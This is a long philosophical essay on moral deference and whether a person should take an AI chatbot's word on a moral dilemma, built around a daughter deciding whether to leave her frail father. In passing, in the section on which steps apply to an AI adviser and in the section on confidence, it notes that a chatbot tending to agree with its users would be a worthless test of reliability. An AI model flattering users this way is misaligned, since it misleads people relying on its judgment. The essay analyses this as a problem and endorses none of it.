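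Fileva thinks all these accounts fail because they look at the believer in isolation. She traces our unease to a commitment to working out moral questions together, which she calls collective moral governance and thinks is widespread in the West. On her view, we treat every adult without a serious cognitive impairment as qualified to judge moral matters, and we think adults have a duty to do so, much as we expect citizens to take part in politics. Everyone's arguments count, and so do their intuitions, since even one person's sense that a conclusion can't be right is some evidence of a mistake. By contrast, we leave physics to physicists because we don't think it would go better if everyone joined in.

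On Fileva's account, we discourage people from citing someone else's authority for their moral beliefs because a community that relies on everyone's moral judgment needs everyone to practice it. If Danielle defends a war and her only reason is that Beth told her it was just, she hasn't done her share of the judging. Fileva therefore puts the burden of proof on the person who defers.

Several things can overturn Fileva's presumption against moral deference. Children, people with severe brain damage and people who are very drunk may defer because they can't do their share of the reasoning. Other people may defer when the stakes are high and deferring gives them the best chance of being right, as in Enoch's argument from moral risk. Fileva is also willing to assume that people may defer to a moral exemplar, as Zagzebski argues. She allows that there may be many exceptions. Joan's case could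 be one, since her father has so much to lose, but she would need a reason to think that the chatbot was more likely to be right than she was, not just that asking it was easier than thinking.

Howell had already considered a similar idea, that working out the moral truth is every moral agent's job. He imagines Gary replying that he never signed up to be a deep moral thinker and doubts he's any good at it, so he quits, and the least he can do is make sure he acts correctly. We wouldn't object if a doctor with the same doubts left medicine, but we don't excuse Gary so easily. Howell concludes that calling moral thinking a job doesn't explain the asymmetry.

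Fileva does better here because she explains why the work needs everyone. Moral questions often call for many perspectives, and no person or group can reliably take account of them all. An authority may also turn out to be selfish or bad. Gary could still say that his moral compass is poor and that the community loses little without it. And a duty to take part doesn't obviously apply to every question. Joan could argue about wars and taxes with her friends every week and still take advice about her father. A community's view of what children owe their parents must come partly from thousands of decisions like hers, but an election result also comes from many individual votes, and most people don't think it's terribly wrong to miss one vote.

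Fileva presents her account mainly as a description of a moral culture that discourages deference. Other traditions are more open to it. Some religious communities expect believers to consult a holy book or a religious leader, and Plato thought philosophers were better placed than others to reason about morality. To show that Joan really does something wrong, a pessimist has to argue that a culture that discourages deference is better, and Fileva does this only briefly.

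### Do moral beliefs need stronger support?

So far, pessimists have mostly conceded that Joan's belief could be well supported. Dular (2017) does not concede this in *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together*. She argues that a moral belief typically needs stronger support than a non-moral one to count as justified or as knowledge.

She builds on a much-discussed pair of cases about a bank. A man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, he seems to know that it will be open this Saturday. If he has an important bill to pay and almost no money in his account, that memory no longer seems to be enough for him to know this, because banks do change their hours. His evidence is the same in both cases, but being wrong would be worse in the second, so he has to rule out more ways he could be wrong.

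Dular thinks that moral beliefs usually carry high costs of this kind, and gives five reasons:

- they tend to move people to act;
- they concern how to live, especially with one another;
- acting on them changes other people's lives as well as one's own;
- they expose people to resentment and blame;
- they affect those who disagree.

The stakes for other people count as well as the stakes for the believer. Otherwise someone who didn't care about morality would have little at stake and could easily get moral knowledge. Dular's claim is about typical moral beliefs, not all of them. Nobody needs much evidence to know that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong, because there is no serious possibility that it isn't.

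On this account, a friend's word may be enough for someone to know the bank's opening hours but not that eating meat is wrong, because it doesn't let them rule out enough of the ways the moral claim could be false. Joan would have to rule out, for instance, that her father needs her company more than he needs a carer, or that the verdict gives too much weight to careers. The chatbot's bare "it would not be wrong" doesn't help her rule out either possibility.

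Using this against deference has two problems. First, as Howell points out about explanations of this kind, some moral questions matter very little, such as whether it is wrong to burp at the table, and some non-moral ones matter enormously, such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing are strong enough. Dular can reply that she is talking about the typical case, and that resentment and blame attach especially to moral beliefs. Second, high stakes can explain why Joan needs a very good source, but not why no source would be good enough. Passengers take an engineer's word about the rivets, and they are right to, because it is excellent evidence.

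The second problem seems more serious. The higher standard applies to moral beliefs however people form them, so Joan has to meet it whether she defers or thinks for herself. Howell, discussing moral disagreement, similarly argues that any general feature of morality that undermines testimony undermines intuition to the same degree. On the earlier figures, if the adviser's 80 right answers in 100 aren't enough for knowledge, Joan's 60 aren't either. She would lack knowledge either way, and Enoch's argument would still favour the adviser.

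### Revising a judgment without forming one

Lee and colleagues explore a compromise, without fully endorsing it. On this view, it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone's word, but it is sometimes reasonable to revise one. They give the example of a diner who calculates his share of the bill as £17.88, then learns that the other nine diners, who are just as good at arithmetic, all got £17.99. He should become less confident, because their answer is higher-order evidence that he has made a mistake. Moral disagreement could give someone the same kind of evidence that his moral judgment is mistaken.

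The compromise fits well with most kinds of pessimism. If the trouble with deference is that it produces moral beliefs without understanding or feeling, then becoming less sure of a belief or suspending judgment avoids that trouble, because neither adds a new belief. Lee and colleagues think the compromise is probably compatible with autonomy too. If Joan learned that someone had drugged her when she last thought about her father, she ought to doubt her conclusion, and in doubting it she would be governing her own thinking.

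If Joan is still undecided, though, she has no judgment to revise, so the chatbot's verdict can't help her in the situation that made her ask. Suppose instead she has concluded that she must stay, and the chatbot disagrees. She could then lose confidence and think again, but if she suspends judgment, she still has to answer the employer by Friday.

Advisers who are more reliable than the person asking raise another difficulty. Suppose Joan and a friend each get 60 decisions right in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so Joan's confidence should fall to 50% and she should suspend judgment. If she instead disagrees with the adviser who gets 80 right, then, as before, she is right in only 12 of their 44 disagreements, so her confidence that she must stay should fall to about 27%. If it's false that she must stay, she may leave, so she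 should now be about 73% confident in the opposite of her original view. Lee and colleagues allow that revising one's confidence sometimes involves forming a new judgment, but they mostly discuss advisers who are no more reliable than the person they advise. They report that Fritz (2018) thinks pessimism permits people to suspend judgment but counts against switching sides. With a much more reliable adviser, Joan could follow that rule only by ignoring part of her evidence.

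Lee and colleagues also ask whether it matters how the adviser lives. Sally and Bertie are equally reliable about morality, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats only steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues think Bertie's opinion should count for less, though they admit that not everyone shares this intuition. They suggest that moral inquiry aims at getting people to act rightly together, and that listening to Bertie doesn't advance this aim. A chatbot has no frail parent, so it can neither follow nor violate its own advice to Joan. If Bertie's opinion counts for less because he is a hypocrite, that objection doesn't apply to the chatbot. If it counts for less because he doesn't join others in acting rightly, the chatbot's opinion may count for less too. But Joan's father is the one who suffers if she gets it wrong, and it would be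 hard to justify to him ignoring an opinion that was as likely to be right as Sally's.

### If the AI were never wrong

If the chatbot never gives a wrong moral verdict but Joan has no way of knowing this, Dular's epistemic charge still applies, because Joan can't rule out that it is wrong about her father. If she does know, she can rule that out, and her belief is extremely well supported. Dular mentions a stricter reading, on which ruling out a possibility means being able to answer the people who raise it. Joan would still fail that test, since she could tell her father only that the chatbot is always right. But the ability she would lack is very close to understanding.

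The compromise about revising judgments is harder to defend as an epistemic rule. If Joan knew that the chatbot never erred, its disagreement would reduce her confidence in her own view to zero, and on a question with two possible answers, that would establish the other answer. A pessimist could still tell her not to form the new judgment, but would need a moral reason for it.

Joan's lack of understanding would still be a fault, though mainly a moral one, because she would have excellent grounds for the verdict but would not act for the reasons that made it right. She could address this by asking for those reasons and thinking them over. Howell's charge is also moral, and he designed it to apply even when the adviser is known to be reliable, but it concerns Joan's character rather than her decision to sign. Inauthenticity would also remain, if it is a fault, though it looks more like falling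 short of a personal ideal than an epistemic or moral wrong.

Of these critics, only Fileva accuses Joan of neglecting a duty to other people, and a perfect AI would weaken that charge considerably. If everyone knew that the AI was always right, consulting everyone's moral compass couldn't bring the community any closer to the truth. Fileva also argues from dignity, quoting Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom for years and feels that he can't even claim to have made his own mistakes. But his employer turned out to be badly misguided, and it is harder to say what Stevens would have had to regret if his employer had been right.

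## The case that uncertainty and perceived reliability reflect social inequality

Stevens was a butler who trusted the wisdom of his employer, a lord. The lord probably never deferred to Stevens about what decency required, though nothing about their moral abilities explains this difference. In *Moral Testimony under Oppression* (2017), an article separate from her dissertation of the same year, Dular argues that inequalities of this kind give people a moral obligation not to defer when they are unsure about a moral question and believe that someone else is more reliable. Enoch and other optimists think deference is most justified in those same conditions.

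### Dular's argument step by step

Dular calls her approach non-ideal moral epistemology, meaning that she studies how unjust social facts affect moral knowledge and testimony. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. How unsure people are, and how reliable they judge others to be, vary with social status.
2. They vary in this way because of oppressive social hierarchies.
3. So when people defer because they are unsure and think someone else is more reliable, many harms result. The most significant is that their deference helps to keep those unjust hierarchies going.
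4. People therefore have a moral obligation not to defer in these conditions.

Dular and Ward, in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, describe how the first step could happen. People learn how far to trust their own judgment mainly from how others respond to it. Someone whom others keep treating as incompetent comes to doubt herself, and people generally judge members of oppressed groups to be less credible. A John Templeton Foundation project description on intellectual humility mentions a Black patient whose obstetrician doesn't believe her about her symptoms, and a student from a marginalised group who gets subtle messages that her ideas needn't be taken seriously. After years of this, someone might well hesitate over a moral question that a more privileged person would answer at once. That makes the first step plausible, but we would have to measure moral confidence to know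 how much it varies with status.

In the second step, Dular claims that oppressive hierarchies themselves, rather than innocent causes, produce these differences in how certain people are of their moral views and how reliable they seem to others. Not every such difference is unjust. Older people, for example, may be surer of their moral views than teenagers because they have dealt with more moral problems.

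For the third step, it helps to think of credibility as its own hierarchy. Dular and Ward argue that this hierarchy and the social one support each other. Low status makes a person seem less credible, which then seems to justify her low status. They give the example of a woman of colour at a large company, who is unlikely to become chief executive if her colleagues don't find her credible.

Suppose Joan takes her question to her old headmaster instead of a chatbot. He has a settled opinion on most things, and people have always listened to him. Joan is used to being told that she is being emotional. He tells her that a daughter's place is with her father, and she accepts this because she thinks he is the better judge. Her family learns his opinion, and the next cousin with a problem goes to see him too. Nobody hears that Joan had begun to suspect her father expects this of her and not of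 her brother because she is the daughter.

Dular bases this moral obligation on the harms that deference causes, not on a claim that advisers like the headmaster are usually wrong. So the argument could apply even if he were more reliable than Joan. It also doesn't depend on Dular's view that moral beliefs need stronger support than other beliefs, because Joan could do harm by deferring even if she had excellent evidence.

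### Who has the obligation, and how strong is it?

Taken literally, the conclusion also forbids the lord to defer to his butler, Stevens, when the lord is unsure and thinks Stevens the better judge. But such deference would hardly perpetuate the hierarchy between them, and might weaken it slightly. Dular's reason therefore supports a narrower obligation, which applies only when people defer to those above them. Even that obligation is awkward, because it gives an extra duty to the people with the least power.

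Other philosophers think a person's duties can depend on her social position. *The Duty to Object* (2018) argues that a person's duty to object depends partly on her status and partly on what others in the conversation or community do. If the same holds for deference, Joan may have a weaker duty to resist the headmaster when several of her relatives are already arguing with him.

Another problem is that Joan's choice barely affects the hierarchy but could greatly affect her father. On the earlier figures, deferring would halve Joan's mistakes, many of which would hurt her family. It seems harsh to tell people with little power that their families must suffer from the extra mistakes for the sake of a tiny effect on society. If everyone in Joan's position reasons like this, the effect is no longer tiny, but that supports a presumption against deferring rather than a ban.

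A duty of self-respect would avoid the worry about tiny effects. Smith reports that the feminist philosopher Carol Hay bases women's duty to resist their own oppression on self-respect, so Joan could have that duty even if her resistance changed nothing. Hay regards it as an imperfect duty, which usually leaves people some freedom about when and how to fulfil it, so Joan wouldn't have to refuse every piece of advice from a headmaster.

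*Epistemic Privilege and Victims' Duties to Resist their Oppression* (2016) defends a duty to resist oppression based on helping fellow victims. Victims are especially well placed to recognise injustice, and on this account they fulfil the duty mainly by testifying, which alerts others that somebody needs help. This suggests a less demanding alternative to refusing to defer. Joan could follow the headmaster's advice for her father's sake and still tell her relatives that she thinks the family treats its daughters unfairly. The headmaster would still influence her decision, but the family would at least hear her view.

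### Whether doubt and trust are good evidence

A related objection is that Joan's doubt and trust are poor guides to who is right. If status raises or lowers people's confidence regardless of how well they judge, the headmaster's greater confidence is weak evidence that he is right. Joan's own doubt is useful higher-order evidence only if she tends to feel less of it when she is right. If she feels it whenever someone important disagrees with her, it is better evidence of her social position than of what she owes her father.

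Joan's belief that the headmaster is reliable has a similar weakness. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* discusses a customer who leaves a restaurant, sees a black man and wonders whether to hand him the car keys. The customer knows that 90% of the valets there are black, which seems like strong evidence that the man is one. But unjust social structures have shaped the patterns that people observe. Joan has grown up seeing headmasters and judges give moral opinions while other people nod. She has good evidence that people consult such men, and she could easily mistake it for evidence that they are right.

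This charge has limits too, because a belief with an unjust origin can still be true. Inequality may have given the headmaster an education and time to think, which may make him a better judge of some questions. Joan may be the better judge of others. Boey (2020), in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, argues that people typically gain moral expertise through experience of the concrete world, and denies that moral philosophers are the best candidates for it. If that's right, years of looking after a frail parent on a low wage might well teach someone more about Joan's question than books would. So the epistemic charge gives Joan a reason not to assume that the headmaster is the better judge, but it doesn't establish that she is.

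It also complicates the usual advice to be humble. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, points out that to think and act, we have to trust our mental abilities, but that this trust is open to revision. People usually read such a remark as a warning against overconfidence, which the headmaster probably needs, but Joan may need to trust her own abilities more.

### Two groups with the same record

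A made-up example can illustrate both charges. Suppose the members of two groups each get 70 out of 100 moral questions right when they judge for themselves. Members of the low-status group think they get only 55 right, while members of the high-status group think they get 85 right. Both groups consult the same adviser and think it gets 75 right. If people defer whenever they think an adviser does better than they do, only the low-status group will defer.

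Suppose the adviser in fact gets 65 right:

| | Low-status group | High-status group |
|---|---|---|
| Right when judging alone | 70 | 70 |
| What members think they get right | 55 | 85 |
| What members think the adviser gets right | 75 | 75 |
| Do they defer? | Yes | No |
| Right in the end | 65 | 70 |

The low-status group gets 5 fewer questions right when it defers. If its members' mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, they give up a correct view on about 24 or 25 questions and correct a mistaken one on about 19 or 20.

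The loss occurs because the low-status group's members underrate themselves, although both groups also overrate the adviser. Even if the low-status group had known the true figure of 65, its members would still have compared it with 55 and deferred. Afterwards they have a worse record than the other group, so anyone who looked only at the results might conclude that their low opinion of themselves had been correct.

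The low-status group's own views also disappear from public discussion, and how much this matters depends on which mistakes the adviser makes. The high-status group is wrong on 30 questions. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, the low-status group would have been right on 21 of those and could have said so. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's, it is right on 19 or 20 of the 30, so people who repeat its verdicts can still correct most of the high-status group's errors. If the adviser instead makes all 30 of the high-status group's mistakes and 5 more of its own, it still gets 65 questions right, but the low-status group now repeats the high-status group's errors and can't correct any of them.

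The two charges need not both hold if the adviser is better than both groups. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 decisions right and both groups still think it gets 75. The low-status group defers and goes from 70 right answers to 80, while the high-status group stays at 70 because it is overconfident. The low-status group's doubts are as poorly founded as before, but they happen to lead to better decisions. Dular's moral argument might still apply, since only one group would be speaking for itself, but refusing to defer would now mean 10 more wrong decisions in every 100. Someone who accepts Enoch's argument from moral risk would probably find that unacceptable, at least for decisions that could seriously hurt other people.

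### Deferring to marginalised people about their own experience

Some philosophers argue that people with more power ought to defer to people with less. Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer* (2022), imagine a restaurant that marks its all-gender toilet with a picture of a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary customer, who doesn't identify simply as a man or a woman, tells the owner that the sign is harmful and should come down, but doesn't explain why. The owner isn't non-binary and meant the sign kindly.

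Pearlman and Williams think the owner has a *prima facie* duty to defer, which is a real duty that other considerations can override. The owner has good epistemic reason to believe the customer if the owner justifiably believes that the customer has more relevant expertise, has no good overriding reason to think the claim false, and is in a position where trusting the customer is appropriate. The owner also has a moral reason, because refusing to believe the customer would be disrespectful, especially given the long history of people ignoring members of such groups. Pearlman and Williams think these reasons together create a duty, even if neither is enough alone.

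This seems to contradict Dular. The owner is unsure about the sign and believes the customer is a better judge of it, which meets both of Dular's conditions for an obligation not to defer. The two positions are compatible, though, if the obligation applies only where the reason for it does. When the owner takes the customer's word, a person with less power gains some influence over one with more, which doesn't perpetuate the hierarchy.

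Pearlman and Williams discuss only impure deference. The customer, for example, knows what it is like to use that toilet as a non-binary person. It is hard to avoid the conflict by applying Dular's argument to pure deference and Pearlman and Williams's to impure deference, because Boey defends pure moral deference and also argues that oppressed people are often better placed to become moral experts on their own oppression. Who defers to whom seems to matter more than whether the deference is pure.

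The direction isn't always clear, because a person can be powerful in one respect and marginalised in another. Suppose the restaurant owner is a recent immigrant who speaks little English, and the customer is a well-known lawyer. The customer still knows more about being non-binary, so Pearlman and Williams's duty applies. But if the lawyer then tells the owner how immigrants should bring up their children, the owner has reason to be wary of deferring. The topic of the advice matters as well as each person's overall status.

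The duty also has exceptions. If the customer's claim goes against a consensus among non-binary people, Pearlman and Williams think the owner should at least suspend belief. If equally trustworthy members of the group disagree, the owner has no duty to defer to any particular one. They also accept Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's warning that the people who get a chance to speak may be the luckier members of their group, so listeners should seek out other members' views too. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, argue that a similar norm of giving preferential treatment to what an alleged victim says can't plausibly apply in every case, partly because there is also a norm of caution about accusing people.

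Some of these exceptions require careful judgment, and a powerful person might find it convenient to believe that one of them applies. Pearlman and Williams partly answer this problem by separating believing someone from acting on what she says. Even if the owner remains unconvinced, he or she has reason to take down the sign, because doing so takes little effort and leaving it up might hurt people.

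### Whether one's own judgment escapes the hierarchy

If oppressive hierarchies influence how confident people are, they presumably also influence what people believe. Joan may feel she ought to stay because she has heard all her life that daughters look after their parents. If so, trusting her own judgment could help keep the hierarchy going, and deferring to a friend who tells her to go might weaken it. This is a problem for Dular's argument, which gives Joan a reason to stop listening to others but no assurance that her own view is free of the same influence.

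Philosophers call it internalised oppression when people absorb oppressive stereotypes about their own group. Pearlman and Williams mention a gay man who testifies that his attraction to men is morally reprehensible. They don't think anyone should defer to him about that, especially if his view contradicts a consensus among gay people. For the same reasons, he should hesitate before trusting his own judgment here.

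Dular and Ward object to the way philosophers often generalise from the fact that some oppressed people have internalised oppressive norms to the conclusion that oppressed people in general are less competent. For example, someone might argue that women can't make autonomous choices because some women have internalised sexism. Dular and Ward accept that internalised oppression exists and is worth studying, but they think these arguments don't provide the evidence they need about how common it is.

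They also argue that people in dominant groups are more likely to accept oppressive norms, because those norms serve their interests. Some women may believe their value lies in their looks, but many more men believe this of women. People can also follow a norm without believing in it. A woman might leave her job to raise her children because men earn more and childcare is expensive, not because she thinks mothers belong at home. Treating her choice as a sign of internalised oppression overlooks her reasons.

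This is a good reply to the objection if the alternative to Joan's judgment is the headmaster's. Joan may have absorbed the idea that daughters should stay at home, but he has probably absorbed it too, and it has never harmed him. The reply is weaker if the alternative is the judgment of a friend who has thought hard about how families treat their daughters. Dular and Ward give reasons to distrust sweeping claims about oppressed people, but these reasons don't show that Joan's judgment on this question is better than her friend's.

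Their warning may also apply to Dular's first step. That step claims that oppression affects people's minds by making them doubt themselves, and a careless listener could take this as another deficiency. But the step is about confidence, not competence, since the low-status group in the example judges as well as the other group but doesn't realise it. Still, Dular and Ward think that attempts to erode oppressed people's self-trust generally fail, and that oppressed people can typically make good decisions despite these attempts, although the decisions become harder. If most people in Joan's position feel some extra doubt but still judge for themselves, the harms in the third step would be smaller than the argument suggests.

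It would also be a mistake to tell Joan that her doubts must come from oppression. Dular and Ward note that self-doubt is normal when considering any major life change, such as buying a house or having children, and leaving a frail father would make most people hesitate. She would do better to look for signs that status is involved, such as whether she would be just as unsure if her brother had the job offer, or whether she was fairly confident until the headmaster frowned. If status does seem to be the cause, her doubt is poor evidence, but it doesn't follow that she should go.

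### Which steps apply to an AI adviser

Dular's argument concerns deference to "another agent" in societies with unjust hierarchies, and a chatbot has no position in a social hierarchy. Applying her argument to AI therefore goes beyond what she claims, and some of its steps fit AI better than others.

The claim about uncertainty applies unchanged to chatbots, because it concerns the person who asks. If years of being dismissed by other people have made Joan doubt her moral judgment, she will also doubt it when she asks a chatbot. In the example of the two groups, both had the same opinion of the adviser, and one deferred only because its members underrated themselves. So even if a chatbot seemed equally reliable to everyone, the people with the least confidence could still defer to it most.

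The claim about perceived reliability is less certain. A chatbot has no title or family money, but its fluent, measured prose resembles that of educated professionals, and people who have learned to trust those who talk that way may trust it too. It may also seem neutral because it has no obvious age or sex. Joan knows the headmaster's age, sex and opinions about daughters, and can take them into account, but she may not ask where the chatbot's view of daughters comes from. People whom officials and doctors have treated badly, however, might distrust anything that sounds official. Trust in chatbots might rise with status, fall with it, or do neither, and only measurement would show which.

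The claim about harm applies only partly to AI. When people defer to the headmaster, he gains standing and may get a seat on another committee. A chatbot can't gain standing in that way, although the company that sells it may well profit. If the hierarchy benefits, it is more likely because the advice favours the values of powerful groups, and showing that it does would take separate evidence about the models' values. Deferring to either adviser can also keep a person's own view from being heard, as when Joan repeats the chatbot's verdict instead of telling the family her suspicion about how it treats its daughters.

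An adviser without rank might also help people resist those who have it. Suppose a cleaner's employer tells her that it is selfish to refuse unpaid overtime when the office is busy. She isn't sure, so she asks a chatbot, which tells her that refusing isn't wrong. She takes its word for it and goes home on time. She meets both of Dular's conditions, because she was unsure and thought the chatbot more reliable than herself. But her deference has weakened her employer's power over her, so Dular's reason for the obligation doesn't seem to apply.

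That result depends on what the chatbot happened to tell her. If it had sided with the employer, she would have had two apparent authorities against her, one of them seemingly impartial. She also hasn't become any better at trusting her own judgment. If Dular and Ward are right that self-trust grows when others affirm one's judgments, she would have done better to give the chatbot her own view and reasons first, and then see whether they stood up to criticism. But agreement from a chatbot that agrees with everybody would give her no good reason for confidence.

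The duty to defer to marginalised people doesn't carry over to chatbots. A chatbot may have learned from thousands of accounts by non-binary people, but it hasn't had any of their experiences. On Pearlman and Williams's account, a speaker who assures someone of something takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener can rightly feel betrayed if it is false. A chatbot probably can't take responsibility in that sense, and doubting a chatbot doesn't in itself disrespect a marginalised person.

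But a chatbot could affect whether people fulfil that duty to each other. Pearlman and Williams say that marginalised people shouldn't have to explain their oppression on demand, and that others are responsible for educating themselves. The restaurant owner could take the sign down and then ask a chatbot why people object to such signs, which would spare the customer from having to explain. Pearlman and Williams allow people to look for more information after they defer, as long as they believe the speaker and aren't trying to undermine what she told them. If, instead, the owner asks the chatbot whether the customer was right, hears that the sign was harmless fun, and leaves it up, the owner has deferred to the chatbot rather than to the customer, who has first-hand experience.

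## Can a user tell whether an AI is morally reliable?

The restaurant owner needs some reason to think the chatbot is a better judge of such things before trusting it over the customer. Joan needs such a reason too. Enoch argues that people should defer to a better judge, but the people who most need one may be the least able to recognise one.

### The credentials problem

Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, calls the difficulty of identifying moral experts the credentials problem. Non-experts are the ones who need to look for moral expertise, but they don't know enough to tell whether advice on a complicated question is correct, so they can't tell whether the adviser is an expert. This would be true even if there were many moral experts.

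Cholbi also thinks that a moral expert must be moved by her own advice, as well as being reliably correct and giving adequate reasons. Otherwise, someone who cared nothing for morality could qualify. He admits that this condition doesn't solve the problem, because a non-expert can't use it to assess anyone's claim to expertise. In later work, Cholbi argues that a moral expert must also know the correct moral theory and use it in her advice. That seems to make experts even harder to identify, since Joan would need some idea of which theory was correct.

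Other fields have independent ways to check experts' claims. If a forecaster predicts rain for tomorrow, anyone can see tomorrow whether she was right. McGrath thinks morality lacks a check of this kind. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she raises a problem for moral realists, who think that there are moral facts whatever anyone believes. If they are right, it's odd that we are so much more suspicious of moral experts than of experts on the weather.

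Joan could try to judge the chatbot the way she would judge a doctor. A doctor has a medical degree, but it's doubtful that any degree makes a person's moral judgments more accurate. Other doctors can vouch for a doctor, but before moral experts could vouch for the chatbot, Joan would have to identify those experts. She could also assess the chatbot's arguments herself, but the better she is at that, the less she needs to defer.

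If nobody can check the chatbot's moral answers, nobody can check Joan's either, so her belief that she gets 60 decisions in 100 right is no better supported than her belief about the chatbot. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, worries that if McGrath is right, he can't regard his own moral judgment as more credible than that of the many people who disagree with him, though he later challenges her view.

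### Recognising good judges

Optimists can reply that we do recognise people who judge better than we do. Sreenivasan's host knew without a moral theory that Gina was a model of generosity. In *Moral Expertise*, Jones and Schroeter think that identifying experts looks hard because philosophers imagine an expert on what is right all things considered. They argue that moral expertise typically has several strands and covers limited areas. Joan's aunt might be good at noticing when a remark will humiliate someone but hopeless about money. Joan could learn that her aunt has this skill by ignoring her warnings a few times and seeing how the other person reacts.

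This reply seems right about people one knows well. It also fits *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, which explains our suspicion of moral deference by the oddness of deferring to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed as oneself to answer the question. If that is right, good evidence that the aunt is better placed than Joan should remove much of that suspicion.

It's less clear that the reply extends to AI. Joan has seen how her aunt treats her own relatives, and she has no comparable evidence about a chatbot. The aunt's skill at recognizing tactless remarks probably carries over to tactless presents, because both depend on noticing how people feel. Joan can't assume that a chatbot that is good at one is also good at the other. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so its past advice may be a poor guide to its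 future advice.

Joan might also be misled by how the chatbot writes. When a person discusses a dilemma carefully and at length, they have usually thought about it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that language models disrupt this link between language and mental capacities. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for perceiving a human-like mind in text that doesn't provide enough evidence of one. They don't claim that every such perception is mistaken, but their argument gives Joan a reason to distrust careful, lengthy discussion as a sign of thought in a chatbot, even though it works well when she judges her aunt.

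Researchers can test an AI more thoroughly than a human adviser by asking it thousands of moral questions, then rewording them and asking again. So Joan might be able to rely on published tests instead of long acquaintance, if the tests measure moral reliability.

### How confident Joan has to be

In the earlier example, Joan gets 60 decisions in 100 right and the chatbot gets either 80 or 50. The threshold for deferring was a credence, or degree of confidence, of one third that the chatbot gets 80 right. If her credence is *q*, she can expect 80*q* + 50(1 − *q*) right decisions by deferring, which is more than 60 only if *q* > 1/3. The threshold is below a half because she would get 20 more decisions right by deferring to a good chatbot, but only 10 fewer by deferring to a bad one.

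More generally, if Joan gets *p* right and the chatbot gets either *h* or *l* right, where *p* is somewhere between the two, deferring pays only if

*q* > (*p* − *l*) / (*h* − *l*)

The threshold rises quickly with Joan's own ability. With the chatbot's two possible scores fixed at 80 and 50, it is as follows:

| Decisions Joan gets right alone | Credence she needs in the chatbot's higher score |
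|---|---|
| 55 | 1/6 |
| 60 | 1/3 |
| 70 | 2/3 |
| 75 | 5/6 |

This makes underrating oneself more harmful. In the earlier example, members of the low-status group got 70 right but thought they got only 55. One of them would defer to this chatbot at any credence above one sixth, though she should defer only above two thirds.

Now suppose Joan gets 60 right and starts with a credence of 25%, so she shouldn't defer yet. She tries the chatbot on ten moral questions, each with two possible answers. If she had an answer key and the chatbot got eight right, her credence should rise to about 70%, well above the threshold. But she can only compare the chatbot's answers with her own. If her mistakes and the chatbot's are unrelated, they will agree on 56% of questions if it is the good kind and on 50% if it is the bad kind. Six agreements in ten should therefore raise her credence only to about 28%.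 She would need hundreds of questions to tell the two kinds apart, and even that test would be unreliable if the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

Joan could instead ask questions whose answers she is sure of, such as whether one may torture people for fun. She could rule out a chatbot that got these wrong. But a mediocre chatbot would get them right too, so she would learn very little from correct answers about the quality of its advice on frail parents. Likewise, any other evidence about the chatbot, including published studies, should make her more confident that it is reliable only if that evidence would be more likely with a reliable chatbot than with an unreliable one.

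### What the chatbot is supposed to be right about

If there is one moral truth, getting 80 answers in 100 right means that 80 match it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that some philosophers infer from the depth of moral disagreement that there are no moral facts to know. Others infer that moral facts are relative to the social group in which people acquired their moral sensibility.

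If moral facts are relative in this way, a chatbot is reliable when it answers correctly by the standards of the user's group. The same verdict could be right for Joan and wrong for someone abroad. The credentials problem would also be easier to solve, because researchers can survey a group. But what most members say may differ from what the group's standards imply.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes roughly this kind of check. Researchers compared the predictions of two older models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. This is possible because predictions can be off in size and still be in the right order, as when a teacher marks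 every essay ten points too high. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. So a user could have some confidence in how such a model ranks two acts, but less in how wrong it rates a bad one.

On the relativist reading, a model could also be reliable for some users and unreliable for others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which language models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. A good score with American participants would therefore be weak evidence of how well the model serves a user in Lagos or Jakarta.

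The right answer may instead depend on the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu take a similar approach in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. Users would give the adviser their moral criteria, and it would give the same output whenever the criteria, the relevant facts and the type of advice were the same. Joan could check such an adviser fairly well, because she can often tell whether a verdict fits what she cares about. But she knows her own values better than it does. If she would therefore get 75 decisions right by this standard, her threshold rises from one third to five sixths.

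In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) object that an adviser of this kind could become an echo chamber. It would reliably tell a cruel person how to be cruel. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the principles a user may supply must be limited, but setting those limits requires taking a moral position. Someone must therefore still decide who is right about morality, though only in extreme cases, where most people would agree.

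Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, propose a standard that doesn't require settling any of this. They think reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral problems, so outside extreme cases researchers shouldn't score models against a correct answer. A model should instead give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. This is a sensible standard for a chatbot, but it isn't enough for Enoch's argument. If reasonable people disagree about what Joan owes her father, a chatbot could meet all four conditions and still be no more likely than she is to be right.

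### Advice that people rate highly

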